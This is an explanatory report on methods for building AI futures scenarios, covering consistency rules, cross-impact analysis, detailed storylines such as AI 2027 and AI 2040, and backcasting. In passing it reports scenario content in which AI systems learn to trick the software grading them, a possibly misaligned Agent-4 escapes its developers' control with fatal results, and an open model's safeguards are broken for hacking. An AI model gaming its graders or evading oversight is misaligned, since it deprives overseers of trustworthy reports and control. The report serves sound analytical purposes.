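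### Nine parameters and four rules

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, examined both pairs and triplets when it built a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 parameters (its word for critical uncertainties) that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that seemed as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses at this stage because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The labour ministry would therefore have to add them back.

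Each parameter has two states, 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not:

| Parameter | Condition for a 1 |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can make the whole of AI research at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed frontier models and biological design tools are sufficient to prevent large-scale misuse |
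| Alignment | Someone knows a robust method for making AI systems share their developer's goals, even when people can no longer give accurate feedback |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Open weights | The public can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations |
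| Rivalry | The American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
| Treaty | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree on binding limits to the development of advanced AI |

Nine two-state parameters give 2⁹ or 512 combinations. The Centre published four rules for removing some of them:

| Combination removed | Reason given | Type of reason | Number removed by this rule alone |
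|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment, no automated research | Misalignment is a smaller risk when AI is less capable | Irrelevance | 128 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no treaty | The two leads cannot coexist without a treaty | Logical contradiction, given an assumption | 64 |
| Open weights with one of the two guardrail states | Misuse matters more to policymakers | Irrelevance | 128 |
| Rivalry, no automated research | Governments would probably not race without the gains from automated research | Causal tension | 128 |

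Some combinations break several rules, so adding up the last column would count them more than once. Five of the eight combinations of alignment, automated research and rivalry are consistent. So are seven of the eight combinations of front-runner, US lead and treaty, and three of the four combinations of open weights and guardrails. No rule applies to useful agents, so both of its states remain possible. That leaves 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations.

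Applying only the consistency rules (front-runner and rivalry) would leave 336 combinations. The two relevance rules remove 126 of these, more than a third, because they seemed less useful.

The front-runner rule comes closest to removing a real contradiction, but it assumes that the front-runner is American. An American company that is a year ahead of every competitor is also a year ahead of the leading Chinese developer, so the US lead can't be under a year. If a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, the best American developer would be behind, which literally counts as "less than a year ahead". The rule therefore also removes scenarios in which China has a long lead and there is no treaty, which a defence ministry might well want to examine. The Centre for Future Generations also reverses its own definition when it explains the rule, describing a narrow US lead as a lead of at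 least a year. On that wording the two leads are compatible, so there is no reason to exclude the combination.

Wording and notation conflict again in the open-weights rule. According to the explanation, the team left out worlds in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted fewer scenarios, not because it thought those worlds unlikely. The notation, however, excludes open weights with guardrails at 0 (insufficient), which would remove the worlds with misuse and keep the others. To match the explanation, the rule would have to exclude guardrails at 1, and even then the match would be loose, because the parameter also covers closed models and biological tools. Either version leaves 210 combinations, but 70 of them differ. The published storylines follow the explanation. In one, hackers use an open model after a research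 collective has broken its safeguards.

The alignment rule removes one of the two alignment states from worlds without automated research. If alignment hardly matters in those worlds, it would be more sensible to stop distinguishing the two states. Taken literally, the rule means that in every remaining world without automated research, someone has solved alignment for systems that people can no longer supervise. The Centre's own scenario of stalled progress does not fit that description, because the AI systems in it keep learning to trick the software that grades them. The team probably meant that alignment could take either state in worlds without automated research. The count is still 210 if each pair of these worlds that differ only in alignment counts as one.

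The rule that ties rivalry to automated AI research depends on a claim about governments' motives. Two governments might each spend more than 10 billion dollars before AI research is automated, because each fears that the other will automate it first. In the scenario of stalled progress, talk of an arms race fades because policymakers stop believing that AI will give them a decisive military edge. If policymakers still believed this, a writer could include the rivalry without automated research.

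Two of the rules apply only to worlds without automated research. These worlds make up half of the original 512 combinations but only 42 of the remaining 210, so a user who expects slow progress has far fewer combinations to choose from.

The published rules also allow some combinations with obvious tensions. In 84 of the 210 combinations, AI agents can triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably do a routine office task of more than five steps. In 48, the United States and China have signed a binding treaty to limit advanced AI but are also running huge projects to outpace each other. Both are possible, since a specialised research system might be useless in an office and governments sometimes break treaties. But each needs an explanation at least as much as rivalry without automated research does, and removing both would cut the list to 102.

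### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The 210 remaining combinations were too many to write up as separate storylines, so the Centre for Future Generations grouped them into clusters and discussed which clusters the set had to include. One example was escalation between the United States and China, with automated research, a narrow US lead and no treaty. Of the 210 combinations, 24 meet these three conditions. The team asked whether differences in open weights or alignment would change the narrative's implications for decisions, and merged the variations that did not into other scenarios.

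This produced ten initial narratives. The team set no target, but it expected readers to absorb no more than about ten. Reducing 210 to ten took more judgement than applying the rules, because similarity depends on what a reader cares about. If two worlds differ only in whether AI agents can do office work, a security analyst may see one narrative and a labour ministry two.

The team then revised its set of scenarios again in response to outside experts. It had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some experts thought states might act more cautiously and settle into a long rivalry between blocs, so the team gave the arms race two endings. The arrival of competitive Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, also led the team to rewrite an ending of its fastest scenario so that developers were spread more widely around the world.

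*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each. AI progress stalls in *Plateau*, and a few companies dominate in *Big AI*. *Arms Race* follows the competition between the United States and China, a serious incident slows development in *Diplomacy*, and self-improving AI drives very rapid progress in *Take-off*. A scenario's two endings can differ a great deal. For example, *Plateau* leads either to cheap, widely available AI that people have had time to get used to, or to the wave of hacking with open models.

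The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges its five scenarios by only two variables, how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Özcan and colleagues concede that neither variable is precisely defined and that the scenarios' positions are approximate. Although the team worked with nine parameters, this arrangement is close to the two-axis grid that morphological analysis is supposed to improve on. The other parameters still shape the storylines. The team says it chose the scenarios "not only for plausibility" but also as diverse and thought-provoking starting points for policy.

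The consistency rules removed 176 of the 512 combinations. Others were removed because they were less relevant, too similar to one another, or more than readers would be willing to read. A ministry can therefore use the ten endings to test a policy under varied conditions, but it shouldn't assume that a combination missing from the set is inconsistent.

### Probabilities that have to agree

Compatibility rules classify a pair of states as acceptable or not, but they don't show how much one development raises or lowers the probability of another. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer tried to capture this in 1966 with cross-impact analysis.

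The first version of the cross-impact method was a card game called *Future*, as Gordon recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994). Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, the back of the card showed how it changed the chances of other events. Players could also invest in a development they favoured, though it was sometimes better to invest in another event that would make it more likely.

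The computer version of 1968 worked in much the same way. The program picked an event at random, used a random number to determine whether it happened, and adjusted the probabilities of the others. Once it had settled every event, it started again. After many runs, the share of runs in which an event happened became its new probability.

With *n* events, experts have to answer *n*² − *n* questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Most studies use between 10 and 40 events, which means 90 to 1,560 answers. If the experts judged each event in isolation when they gave the initial probabilities, the simulation supplies the interactions. If they had already allowed for the other events, their answers have to agree with one another.

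Using Gordon's figures, suppose the ministry's experts give automated AI research a 60 per cent chance by 2030 and mass office layoffs a 50 per cent chance. Out of 100 possible futures, 60 have automated research and 50 have layoffs. At least ten must have both, since 60 and 50 add up to 110, and at most 50 can have both. The probability of layoffs given automated research therefore lies between 10/60 and 50/60, or between 0.17 and 0.83. In general, for events A and B:

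(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

A limit that comes out below 0 is set to 0, and one above 1 is set to 1. An expert who puts the chance of layoffs given automated research at 0.9 has to change at least one of the three numbers, but the arithmetic doesn't show which one is wrong. Gordon counts what participants learn from resolving such inconsistencies among the main benefits of the method.

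Estimates can each stay within these limits and still be inconsistent with one another, as in Gordon's sample table. One event there has a probability of 0.25 and another 0.40. If the first happens, the second rises to 0.50, and if the second happens, the first rises to 0.60. The chance that both happen is then either 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 or 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, depending on which event you start from. If the initial probabilities already allow for the other events, these can't both be right. To agree with the other three numbers, the 0.60 would have to be about 0.31. Few experts would notice this without doing the calculation, and a study with 40 events has 780 pairs of events to reconcile.

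### Adding up the influences

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed *cross-impact balance* in 2001 and described it in detail in 2006. The method uses no probabilities. Experts judge only whether a state of one factor promotes or hinders a state of another, and how strongly, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. The calculation is mostly addition. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) mentions the criticism that expert judgements are too weak a basis for the complex calculations of the older methods.

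To test a scenario, the analyst takes one factor and, for each of its possible states, adds up the influences from the states that the scenario assigns to the other factors. She repeats this for every factor. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, the state it assigns has the highest total or ties for the highest.

A hypothetical example with three factors shows the whole procedure. In it, AI progress is fast or slow, great-power rivalry is high or low, and an international treaty exists or does not.

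| Push towards | Progress fast | Progress slow | Rivalry high | Rivalry low | Treaty yes | Treaty no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | – | +1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| High rivalry | +2 | −2 | – | – | −3 | +1 |
| A treaty | +1 | −1 | −2 | +2 | – | – |

The first row means that rivalry speeds progress a little because governments spend more, while a treaty slows it considerably. The last row is based on the assumption that fast progress frightens governments and makes them slightly more likely to negotiate. The scores for opposite states are always the same number with the sign reversed, since whatever favours fast progress works against slow progress. Weimer-Jehle recommends scores that cancel out in this way but does not require them.

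Take fast progress, high rivalry and no treaty. Fast progress receives +1 from rivalry and +2 from the absence of a treaty, so its total is +3 and that of slow progress is −3. High rivalry also receives +3. A treaty receives +1 from fast progress and −2 from rivalry, a total of −1, so "no treaty" leads with +1. All three chosen states have the highest totals, and the scenario is consistent. The same sums for all eight combinations give:

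| Progress, rivalry, treaty | Total for fast | Total for high | Total for a treaty | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, high, yes | −1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| **Fast, high, no** | +3 | +3 | −1 | **Yes** |
| Fast, low, yes | −3 | −1 | +3 | No |
| Fast, low, no | +1 | +3 | +3 | No |
| Slow, high, yes | −1 | −5 | −3 | No |
| Slow, high, no | +3 | −1 | −3 | No |
| **Slow, low, yes** | −3 | −5 | +1 | **Yes** |
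| Slow, low, no | +1 | −1 | +1 | No |

Cross-impact balance is a stricter test than checking that each pair of outcomes is compatible. A team that checked pairs might exclude high rivalry together with a treaty and keep the other six combinations, whereas cross-impact balance keeps only two. For example, fast progress, low rivalry and no treaty contains no incompatible pair, but it fails because fast progress and the lack of a treaty both push governments towards rivalry. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the combinations that pass as equilibria whose parts support one another. Most people don't mean anything this strict by "consistent", so readers should know which meaning a report uses.

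The method also reveals indirect effects that people tend to miss. Weimer-Jehle gives the example of five people who each agree with a statement, reject it or have no opinion, and who influence one another to different degrees. Only two of the 243 combinations of opinions are consistent. In both, two people who do not influence each other directly hold the same opinion because others connect them.

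### How much depends on one score

Experts could easily disagree about the treaty's effect on progress. The Centre for Future Generations' definition of a treaty includes agreements that leave the most advanced development to designated international companies. Such companies might move slowly under close supervision, or pool the world's chips and researchers and move quickly. Suppose the ministry accepts the second view and changes the treaty's push towards fast progress from −2 to +1.

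A third scenario then becomes consistent: fast progress, low rivalry and a treaty. The treaty contributes +1 to fast progress and low rivalry contributes −1, so fast and slow progress tie at zero. Because of this tie, slow progress with low rivalry and a treaty also remains consistent. If the treaty contributed 0 to fast progress, the new scenario would become inconsistent again, and if it contributed +2, the slow-progress scenario would become inconsistent instead.

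This is more informative for a ministry than the original pair of scenarios. The combination of fast progress, high rivalry and no treaty passes the consistency test at all of these scores, so the ministry should test its budget against that scenario whichever expert is right. How fast AI would advance under a treaty is an open question, and the ministry now knows that the answer depends on one disputed judgement. Publishing only the first two scenarios would suggest that a treaty and fast progress cannot occur together.

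The Centre for Future Generations made a similar change without any arithmetic. Experts questioned its assumption that an arms race leads to acute conflict, and weakening that link made a second ending possible.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that all of these numbers are opinions. The Cascade Institute (2026), a Canadian research centre, modelled the world in 2040 using 11 factors with 45 states in total. This required 1,832 judgements, one for every pairing of states from different factors, which the software then uses to test about four million combinations. Few readers will check 1,832 numbers, and a precise-looking result can hide careless judgements.

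Defenders can answer that the judgements are made anyway, and that a table lets others see and dispute them. Analysts can also vary the scores. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, attached a confidence level to each score in a study of Germany's energy transition in which a language model played the experts. They drew new scores for each of 10,000 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the highest-confidence scores and 1.5 for the lowest, and recorded where each run ended. With a standard deviation of 1.5, a score of +1 turns negative in roughly a quarter of the draws.

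This deals with doubts that the experts admit to but does little about a mistake they all share and feel sure of. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, extends the method further but warns against "mistaking elicitation for identification", which means treating experts' opinions as measurements of how the world works. He calls the method structured expert judgement, suitable for exploring and stress-testing, and thinks some researchers have pushed it too far into policy appraisal.

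Another objection is that the world is seldom in balance. In the example, fast progress, low rivalry and no treaty fails the test, so the method discards it, but the world could easily pass through that combination on its way to another. It may even be the most important combination for a government, because the choice between the two consistent scenarios arises there. If the powers begin to race first, the world settles into fast progress, high rivalry and no treaty. If they sign a treaty first, progress slows and the world settles into the other consistent scenario.

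The procedure that Weimer-Jehle calls succession starts from an inconsistent scenario, changes the factors that do not fit, and repeats this until the scenario stops changing or begins to cycle. Weimer-Jehle gives four rules for which factors should change first. All four lead to the same consistent scenarios, but the number of starting points that lead to each one can differ between rules. Ross adds a measure of how far a scenario is from balance at each step, so that an analyst can follow the disturbance after a shock. A planner can then treat the consistent scenarios as states in which the world might settle and use the unstable ones to describe the years in between. Ross and Ross concede that the method still does not represent breaks in which the rules of the system change.

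Cycles can be a problem for consistency tests. Suppose strict regulation makes AI accidents rare, rare accidents lead politicians to relax the regulation, lax regulation makes accidents frequent, and frequent accidents bring strict regulation back. None of the four combinations of regulation (strict or lax) and accidents (rare or frequent) is consistent, so a team that keeps only consistent scenarios would have none left, even though many people would find the cycle quite believable. Ross reports the criticism that consistency tests can admit very few scenarios or none.

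Surprises are harder to accommodate because a table of influences records what experts believe today, and surprises often contradict those beliefs. Someone who scored rivalry as a strong obstacle to a treaty would exclude a world in which two rivals sign one because their rivalry has scared them. Ross offers two ways to widen the search. Analysts can run the same factors with several tables, each based on a different view of how the world works, or they can sample the uncertain scores and look for outcomes that are rare under the central table. Neither method can find a development that nobody put on the list, since, as Gordon points out, a study excludes any influence missing from its set of events. The easiest precaution is to keep the rejected combinations, with the reason for each rejection, and to reread them when something unexpected happens.

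*Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) raises a more technical objection. Risk assessors usually want estimates that may be too high but never too low, and a method without probabilities can't guarantee that. If a disastrous combination fails the consistency test by one point, it is left out of the results, and a careless reader may assume its risk is zero. The paper proposes a version that uses probabilities instead. Leaving out such a combination matters less for a ministry testing a budget under varied conditions than for an engineer certifying a reactor.

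### Cross-impact methods and advanced AI

Cross-impact studies of advanced AI are scarce. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other industries, recommends cross-impact analysis to companies trying to build AGI, which could use it before particularly important decisions, for instance to understand how competition among them might develop over the next few years. The review cites one 2023 study that used the technique to generate scenarios of the global AI landscape. The *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* at ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute where the method originated, lists energy, climate and sustainability research as typical fields of application.

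The amount of work is probably manageable. The Centre for Future Generations' nine parameters would need 144 scores, assuming that pushes towards opposite states cancel out, and a complete check of compatible pairs would also take 144 judgements. Justifying the scores is a bigger problem. Energy researchers can draw on decades of evidence about how carbon prices affect investment, but nobody has yet observed how a treaty affects automated AI research. A table for advanced AI would therefore contain many low-confidence scores. A careful analysis might find that almost every scenario is consistent under at least one analyst's scores, which would still be useful to know before a ministry rules any of them out.

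A combination that passes the test still lacks a sequence of events. Ross and Ross warn that balance is necessary but not sufficient for a coherent narrative. In the example, slow progress, low rivalry and a treaty support one another well enough once they are all in place. But the ministry cannot tell from the totals why governments that trusted each other reasonably well would negotiate a treaty to restrain a technology that was hardly advancing. Perhaps progress had been fast until an accident in 2027, or perhaps the treaty came first and caused the slowdown. The ministry would face different problems in the two cases, and it can tell them apart only if somebody writes down what happens each year.

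## Detailed storylines and the models behind them

Writers can develop a scenario in almost any amount of detail. For the world of slow progress, low rivalry and a treaty, the ministry could write one sentence about 2030, a page with an entry for each year, or a hundred pages that give the month of the accident and the number of chips in each country. Each added detail is another claim that readers can check and that could be wrong.

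### One year at a time

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote an early year-by-year storyline about AI in a blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He began with an imagined history of 2022, took it as given, wrote the most realistic 2023 he could, and repeated this for each year through 2026. He had meant to continue to AGI, but lost his nerve and published the years he had finished.

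This procedure connects each year to the one before, but it doesn't always produce the most likely story. Suppose the ministry gives a treaty in 2027 a 40 per cent chance. Without a treaty, 2028 could go three equally likely ways, so each of those two-year stories has a probability of 0.6 × 1/3, or 20 per cent. With a treaty, one course of events for 2028 has a 90 per cent chance, so that story has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 per cent. A writer who always picks the most likely next event would leave out the treaty and miss the most likely story. Drafting several branches before choosing one reduces this risk.

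Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland later taught a workshop on scenario writing. Participants wrote their storylines in stages and reviewed them in groups of three, so each draft had two readers besides its author. If a storyline includes a treaty in 2027, those readers are more likely than the author to ask who proposed it and why the other side signed.

The Centre for Future Generations also drafted its scenarios year by year. When two scenarios began alike, it used the same text for both until an event set them apart. If a scenario had no powerful open models, the Centre explained why instead of leaving the subject out, which made omissions easier to spot.

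In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published AI 2027 through the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. They wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each following period until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and began again. More than a hundred people gave feedback, and the team also drew on games in which people played governments and companies.

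The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to automate its own research. It splits when OpenBrain, with a Chinese competitor two months behind, has to decide what to do with Agent-4, a system that speeds up research fifty-fold but may not share its developers' goals. In one ending, which the team wrote by repeatedly asking what would happen next, the company presses on and humanity dies. The team wrote the other ending afterwards, already knowing roughly where it had to arrive, because it wanted a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

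The AI Futures Project continued the review after publication by offering readers $100 for each error they found, at least $250 for changing its mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. A bounty on errors makes little sense for a scenario that only describes "fast progress and slow adoption", because such a scenario makes too few claims that could be wrong.

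### What the details are for

To write a detailed storyline, the writer has to fill gaps that are easy to miss in a summary. Suppose the ministry's summary reads, "In 2028 insurers replace half their clerks with AI agents." To describe that year month by month, the writer has to decide when the insurers buy the agents, how long they test them alongside the old systems, and how much notice they must give the staff. If they buy in January, test for nine months and give three months' notice, the clerks start looking for work in 2029. A ministry that had put the retraining money into its 2028 budget would have paid for courses before the clerks needed them.

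The objection to detail comes from elementary probability. The probability that several events all happen can never exceed the probability of any one of them. A storyline can be improbable as a whole even if every step seemed likely when the writer added it. If a storyline has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once all the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. With twenty such steps, the probability drops to about 1 per cent.

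Readers tend to find a storyline more probable as it gains detail, although added detail can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known problem, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

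Another of their experiments is closer to scenario work. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. Adding a cause more than tripled the estimate, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

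Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody knowingly gave two contradictory answers. The first group may not have thought of Poland, in which case its estimate could have been the worse of the two. The experiment therefore gives the ministry a reason to write detailed stories, since they can bring to mind a route to mass layoffs that everyone had overlooked, and a reason to distrust them, since they can also make that route seem far more probable than it is. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges this danger, citing the psychological finding that people rate easily imagined events as more likely.

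Defenders of detailed storylines reply that one storyline stands for a family of similar paths. Hardly anyone cares whether the accident happens in March 2027 or in May, or whether the first insurer to lay off clerks is in London or Leeds. If the ministry widens "March 2027" to "some time between 2026 and 2028", and loosens the other nine steps in the same way, each step might have a 95 per cent chance given the earlier ones. The family would then have a probability of about 60 per cent. The layoffs would be even more likely, because paths outside the family also lead to them. The 11 per cent therefore applies only to the exact sequence, and the outcome can be much more likely.

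This reply is sound, but it only helps readers who know which details they can change. If the accident matters because it frightens governments into a treaty, its date can shift by a year, but it must still come before the treaty. The AI Futures Project concedes that a scenario on its own doesn't show which details the argument depends on or which ones its writers feel sure of, so debates can get stuck on minor points. It recommends adding footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements. It would be simpler for the ministry to list the steps on which the ending depends and mark everything else as illustration.

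### Stories with numbers in them

Dates and quantities can contradict each other, just as events can. Joseph Alcamo's *story-and-simulation* approach, developed for environmental assessments, is meant to prevent this. A panel of experts and stakeholders drafts the storylines. Modellers turn them into numbers, run their models and report back to the panel, which revises the storylines. The two groups repeat this until the storylines are consistent with the numbers.

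The ministry's panel might write that income tax receipts collapse after half of all clerks lose their jobs. Suppose clerks make up 10 per cent of employees and earn 70 per cent of the average wage. If half of them stop earning, total wages fall by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 3.5 per cent. This would hurt the treasury, but it is too small a fall to call a collapse. The panel has to use a milder word, add job losses in better-paid occupations, or explain why wages fall for people who keep their jobs.

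Climate research has the most developed example. The *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* are five storylines of the twenty-first century: sustainability, a middle road, regional rivalry, inequality, and growth driven by fossil fuels. Researchers projected population, education, urbanisation and income for each storyline. The world has about 7 billion people in 2100 under sustainability and more than 12 billion under regional rivalry. Several teams then used these projections in models of energy and land use to calculate emissions. The basic pathways contain no new climate policy, for the same reason that the British AI scenarios leave out new UK policies.

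The models also ruled out some storylines. When the teams tried to combine regional rivalry with the emission cuts needed to hold warming to about two degrees, none of their models found a solution. A panel working without models could easily have written that scenario. The result depends on the models' assumptions, but several teams using different models reached it.

Writers of AI scenarios have no comparable set of models. The Centre for Future Generations lists the climate pathways among its examples, but it worked mostly in one direction, deriving numbers from its stories. For each year, it estimated the computation used in the largest training run and the best score on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark that compares AI systems with human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks.

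For the training runs, it started from 4.6 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in 2024 and gave each scenario an annual growth factor, which then declines because electricity, chips and data become harder to obtain. If the slowdown rate multiplies the growth factor every year, training runs in *Take-off* grow by a factor of 3.5 in the first year, 3.15 in the second and about 2.8 in the third. With initial growth *g* and slowdown *s*, the largest run after *n* years is then

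4.6 × 10²⁶ × gⁿ × s^(n(n−1)/2)

The last two columns of the table give this formula's results for 2028, with and without the slowdown. They leave out the adjustments the Centre made for particular events, such as the major incident in *Diplomacy* that slows training in 2028.

| Scenario | Initial growth factor | Slowdown per year | Largest run in 2028 without slowdown | Largest run in 2028 with slowdown |
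|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Big AI | 3 | 0.8 | 3.7 × 10²⁸ | 9.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | 0.85 | 5.1 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | 0.875 | 5.1 × 10²⁸ | 2.3 × 10²⁸ |
| Take-off | 3.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²⁸ |

The slowdown matters more than the initial growth. Without the slowdown, the largest run in *Take-off* would be about four times the size of the largest in *Plateau* by 2028, but with it the difference is about 17 times. In *Plateau* the growth factor falls to 0.86 in the fourth year, so the largest run of 2028 is smaller than that of 2027. This fits the scenario's ending, in which companies stop training new large models.

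*Take-off* fits less well. In this storyline from the Centre for Future Generations, the leading models of summer 2028 have used more than 10²⁹ operations. The growth rule gives at most 6.9 × 10²⁸ by the end of that year, even if nothing slows down. Part of the gap may arise because the storyline's figure includes a great deal of training after the main run. The Centre also describes benchmark scores in *Take-off* rising steadily by 0.2 to 0.25 a year, but its estimate for 2025 is 1.21, which is 0.46 above the 2024 score of 0.75.

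These mismatches matter little, because the Centre asks readers to compare the scenarios with one another and not to rely on single values. Since the writers derived the numbers from the stories, comparing the two can only show whether the writers contradicted themselves. Testing whether they were wrong about the world would take a model built on other evidence.

### The timeline model of AI 2027

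The AI 2027 team published five supplements with its story, on computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after automation, the goals of AI systems, and security. The team wrote them alongside the story, and they influenced the plot to different degrees. Work on the security supplement, for example, led to no large changes but supported the assumption that China would steal an American model.

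The timelines supplement estimated when AI systems would become superhuman coders, able to do the work of a leading company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. One of its methods started from RE-Bench and added time for abilities the benchmark doesn't cover. The other extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In one version, that length doubled at regular intervals, and in another, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before.

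The second version grows faster than exponentially. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6. The time needed for *n* doublings is 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which stays below 45 however large *n* becomes, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in less than four years.

| Doublings needed | Constant 4.5 months each | Each 10 per cent shorter |
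|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 90 months | 40 months |
| 30 | 135 months | 43 months |

With ten extra doublings to complete, AI starts from tasks about a thousand times shorter. On the accelerating curve, this delays it by about ten months at first and then by only three or four.

A physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025. He objected that the accelerating curve reaches infinity at a fixed date almost regardless of current ability, that the supplement barely justified this shape, and that the curve fitted METR's earlier data poorly. Many other curves fit the same few points about as well but give very different dates. He thought the elaborate simulations gave readers a false impression of rigour.

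Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted some mistakes, promised corrections and paid titotal $500. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and did not think the model had been too rough to publish. They argue for acceleration on the grounds that an AI able to do any task a human can do, however long, has an infinite time horizon by definition, so the curve must bend upwards at some point if such an AI ever arrives. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the bend had begun by 2025 or that 10 per cent is the right rate, and the forecast date depends on both.

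For readers of the storyline, the dispute is mainly about when events happen. If superhuman coders arrive in 2031 instead of 2027, OpenBrain could still face the same decision about Agent-4. But the ministry's retraining programme would have four more years, and new laws or a different American president could change the outcome of that decision. A team that changes the date therefore has to rewrite much of the story.

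### Working back from success

A storyline can also test a plan. One way is to work backwards from the goal, a method the energy researcher John Robinson named *backcasting* in 1982. Suppose the ministry wants every displaced clerk to have a paid training place by 2030. The colleges would need to hire teachers in 2029, parliament would have to approve the money in 2028, and the ministry would need pilot results in 2027. If the pilot takes two years, it should have begun in 2025, so the ministry has to shorten the pilot or move the target.

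The AI Futures Project uses a related test called *scenario scrutiny*, in which a policy's supporter tries to write a plausible story where the policy makes the world better. After every step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that no actor could do better for itself by acting differently. The AI Futures Project treats a failure to write such a story as a serious warning, but writing one only meets a minimum requirement and isn't enough to justify the policy.

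In scenario scrutiny, the planner chooses a favourable world and only has to make it believable, whereas a stress test exposes a plan to several worlds that somebody else has written. Policies can still fail in several ways. Some turn out to have no content. A supporter of "democratic, multinational development of AGI", for example, may be unable to describe what anybody would do. Others rest on a poor analogy. Retraining helped in earlier waves of automation, but if AI can do all office work and then learns to control robots, a ministry that proposes retraining has to name the jobs it is training people for. A country that plans to win the race to AGI has to decide what to do in the year before its rival catches up.

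The test also changed the team's own plan. The team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had superhuman coders. When it wrote this down, it realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It therefore added a crash programme for verification technology some years earlier in the plan. This small-scale backcasting turned a vague hope for an agreement into a programme that a government could fund now.

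Policies with modest aims are harder to judge this way. Strict liability for AI developers would do little in the world of AI 2027, where the company must choose between losing control of Agent-4 and losing the race to China, but it might work well in a world where the main danger is misuse and the courts have time to act. The AI Futures Project suggests that supporters of such a policy write a story in which it matters, then ask how likely that story is and how far they had to depart from their usual expectations to write it.

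The equilibrium question can also mislead. One reader of the proposal objected that governments often act from vanity or whim, citing American tariffs. AI Futures Project allows for such behaviour as long as the story explains the reason for it. A writer should probably be more suspicious of irrational behaviour when it helps the plan than when it harms it. The question also doesn't correct for differences in writers' abilities. A skilful writer can make a bad policy succeed on paper, and a good policy may fail because its supporter has little imagination. Outside reviewers can catch some of the bad policies that succeed, but the good ones that fail are harder to notice because an abandoned story leaves nothing to review.

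### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, its largest attempt at such a test. The announcement calls the scenario a recommendation, "not a prediction", that is plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the rule of construction in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States makes only good decisions, because the writers decree it. Every other country follows its own interests, and tries to thwart America where that pays. The main steps depend on rather different things:

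| Period | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 2028–29 | AI dominates an American election, and the new president offers China joint regulation | Leaders in both countries see the danger |
| After the deal | Both countries trace their chips and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect | Inspectors find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and verification devices are ready within one or two years |
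| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger AI below a ceiling that both countries raise together | Regulators agree on what is too dangerous |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at the level of the best human experts, and these systems work on alignment | People can control AI systems that may be misaligned |
| 2040 | Governments hand some powers to AI, and superintelligence follows | Alignment research has succeeded |

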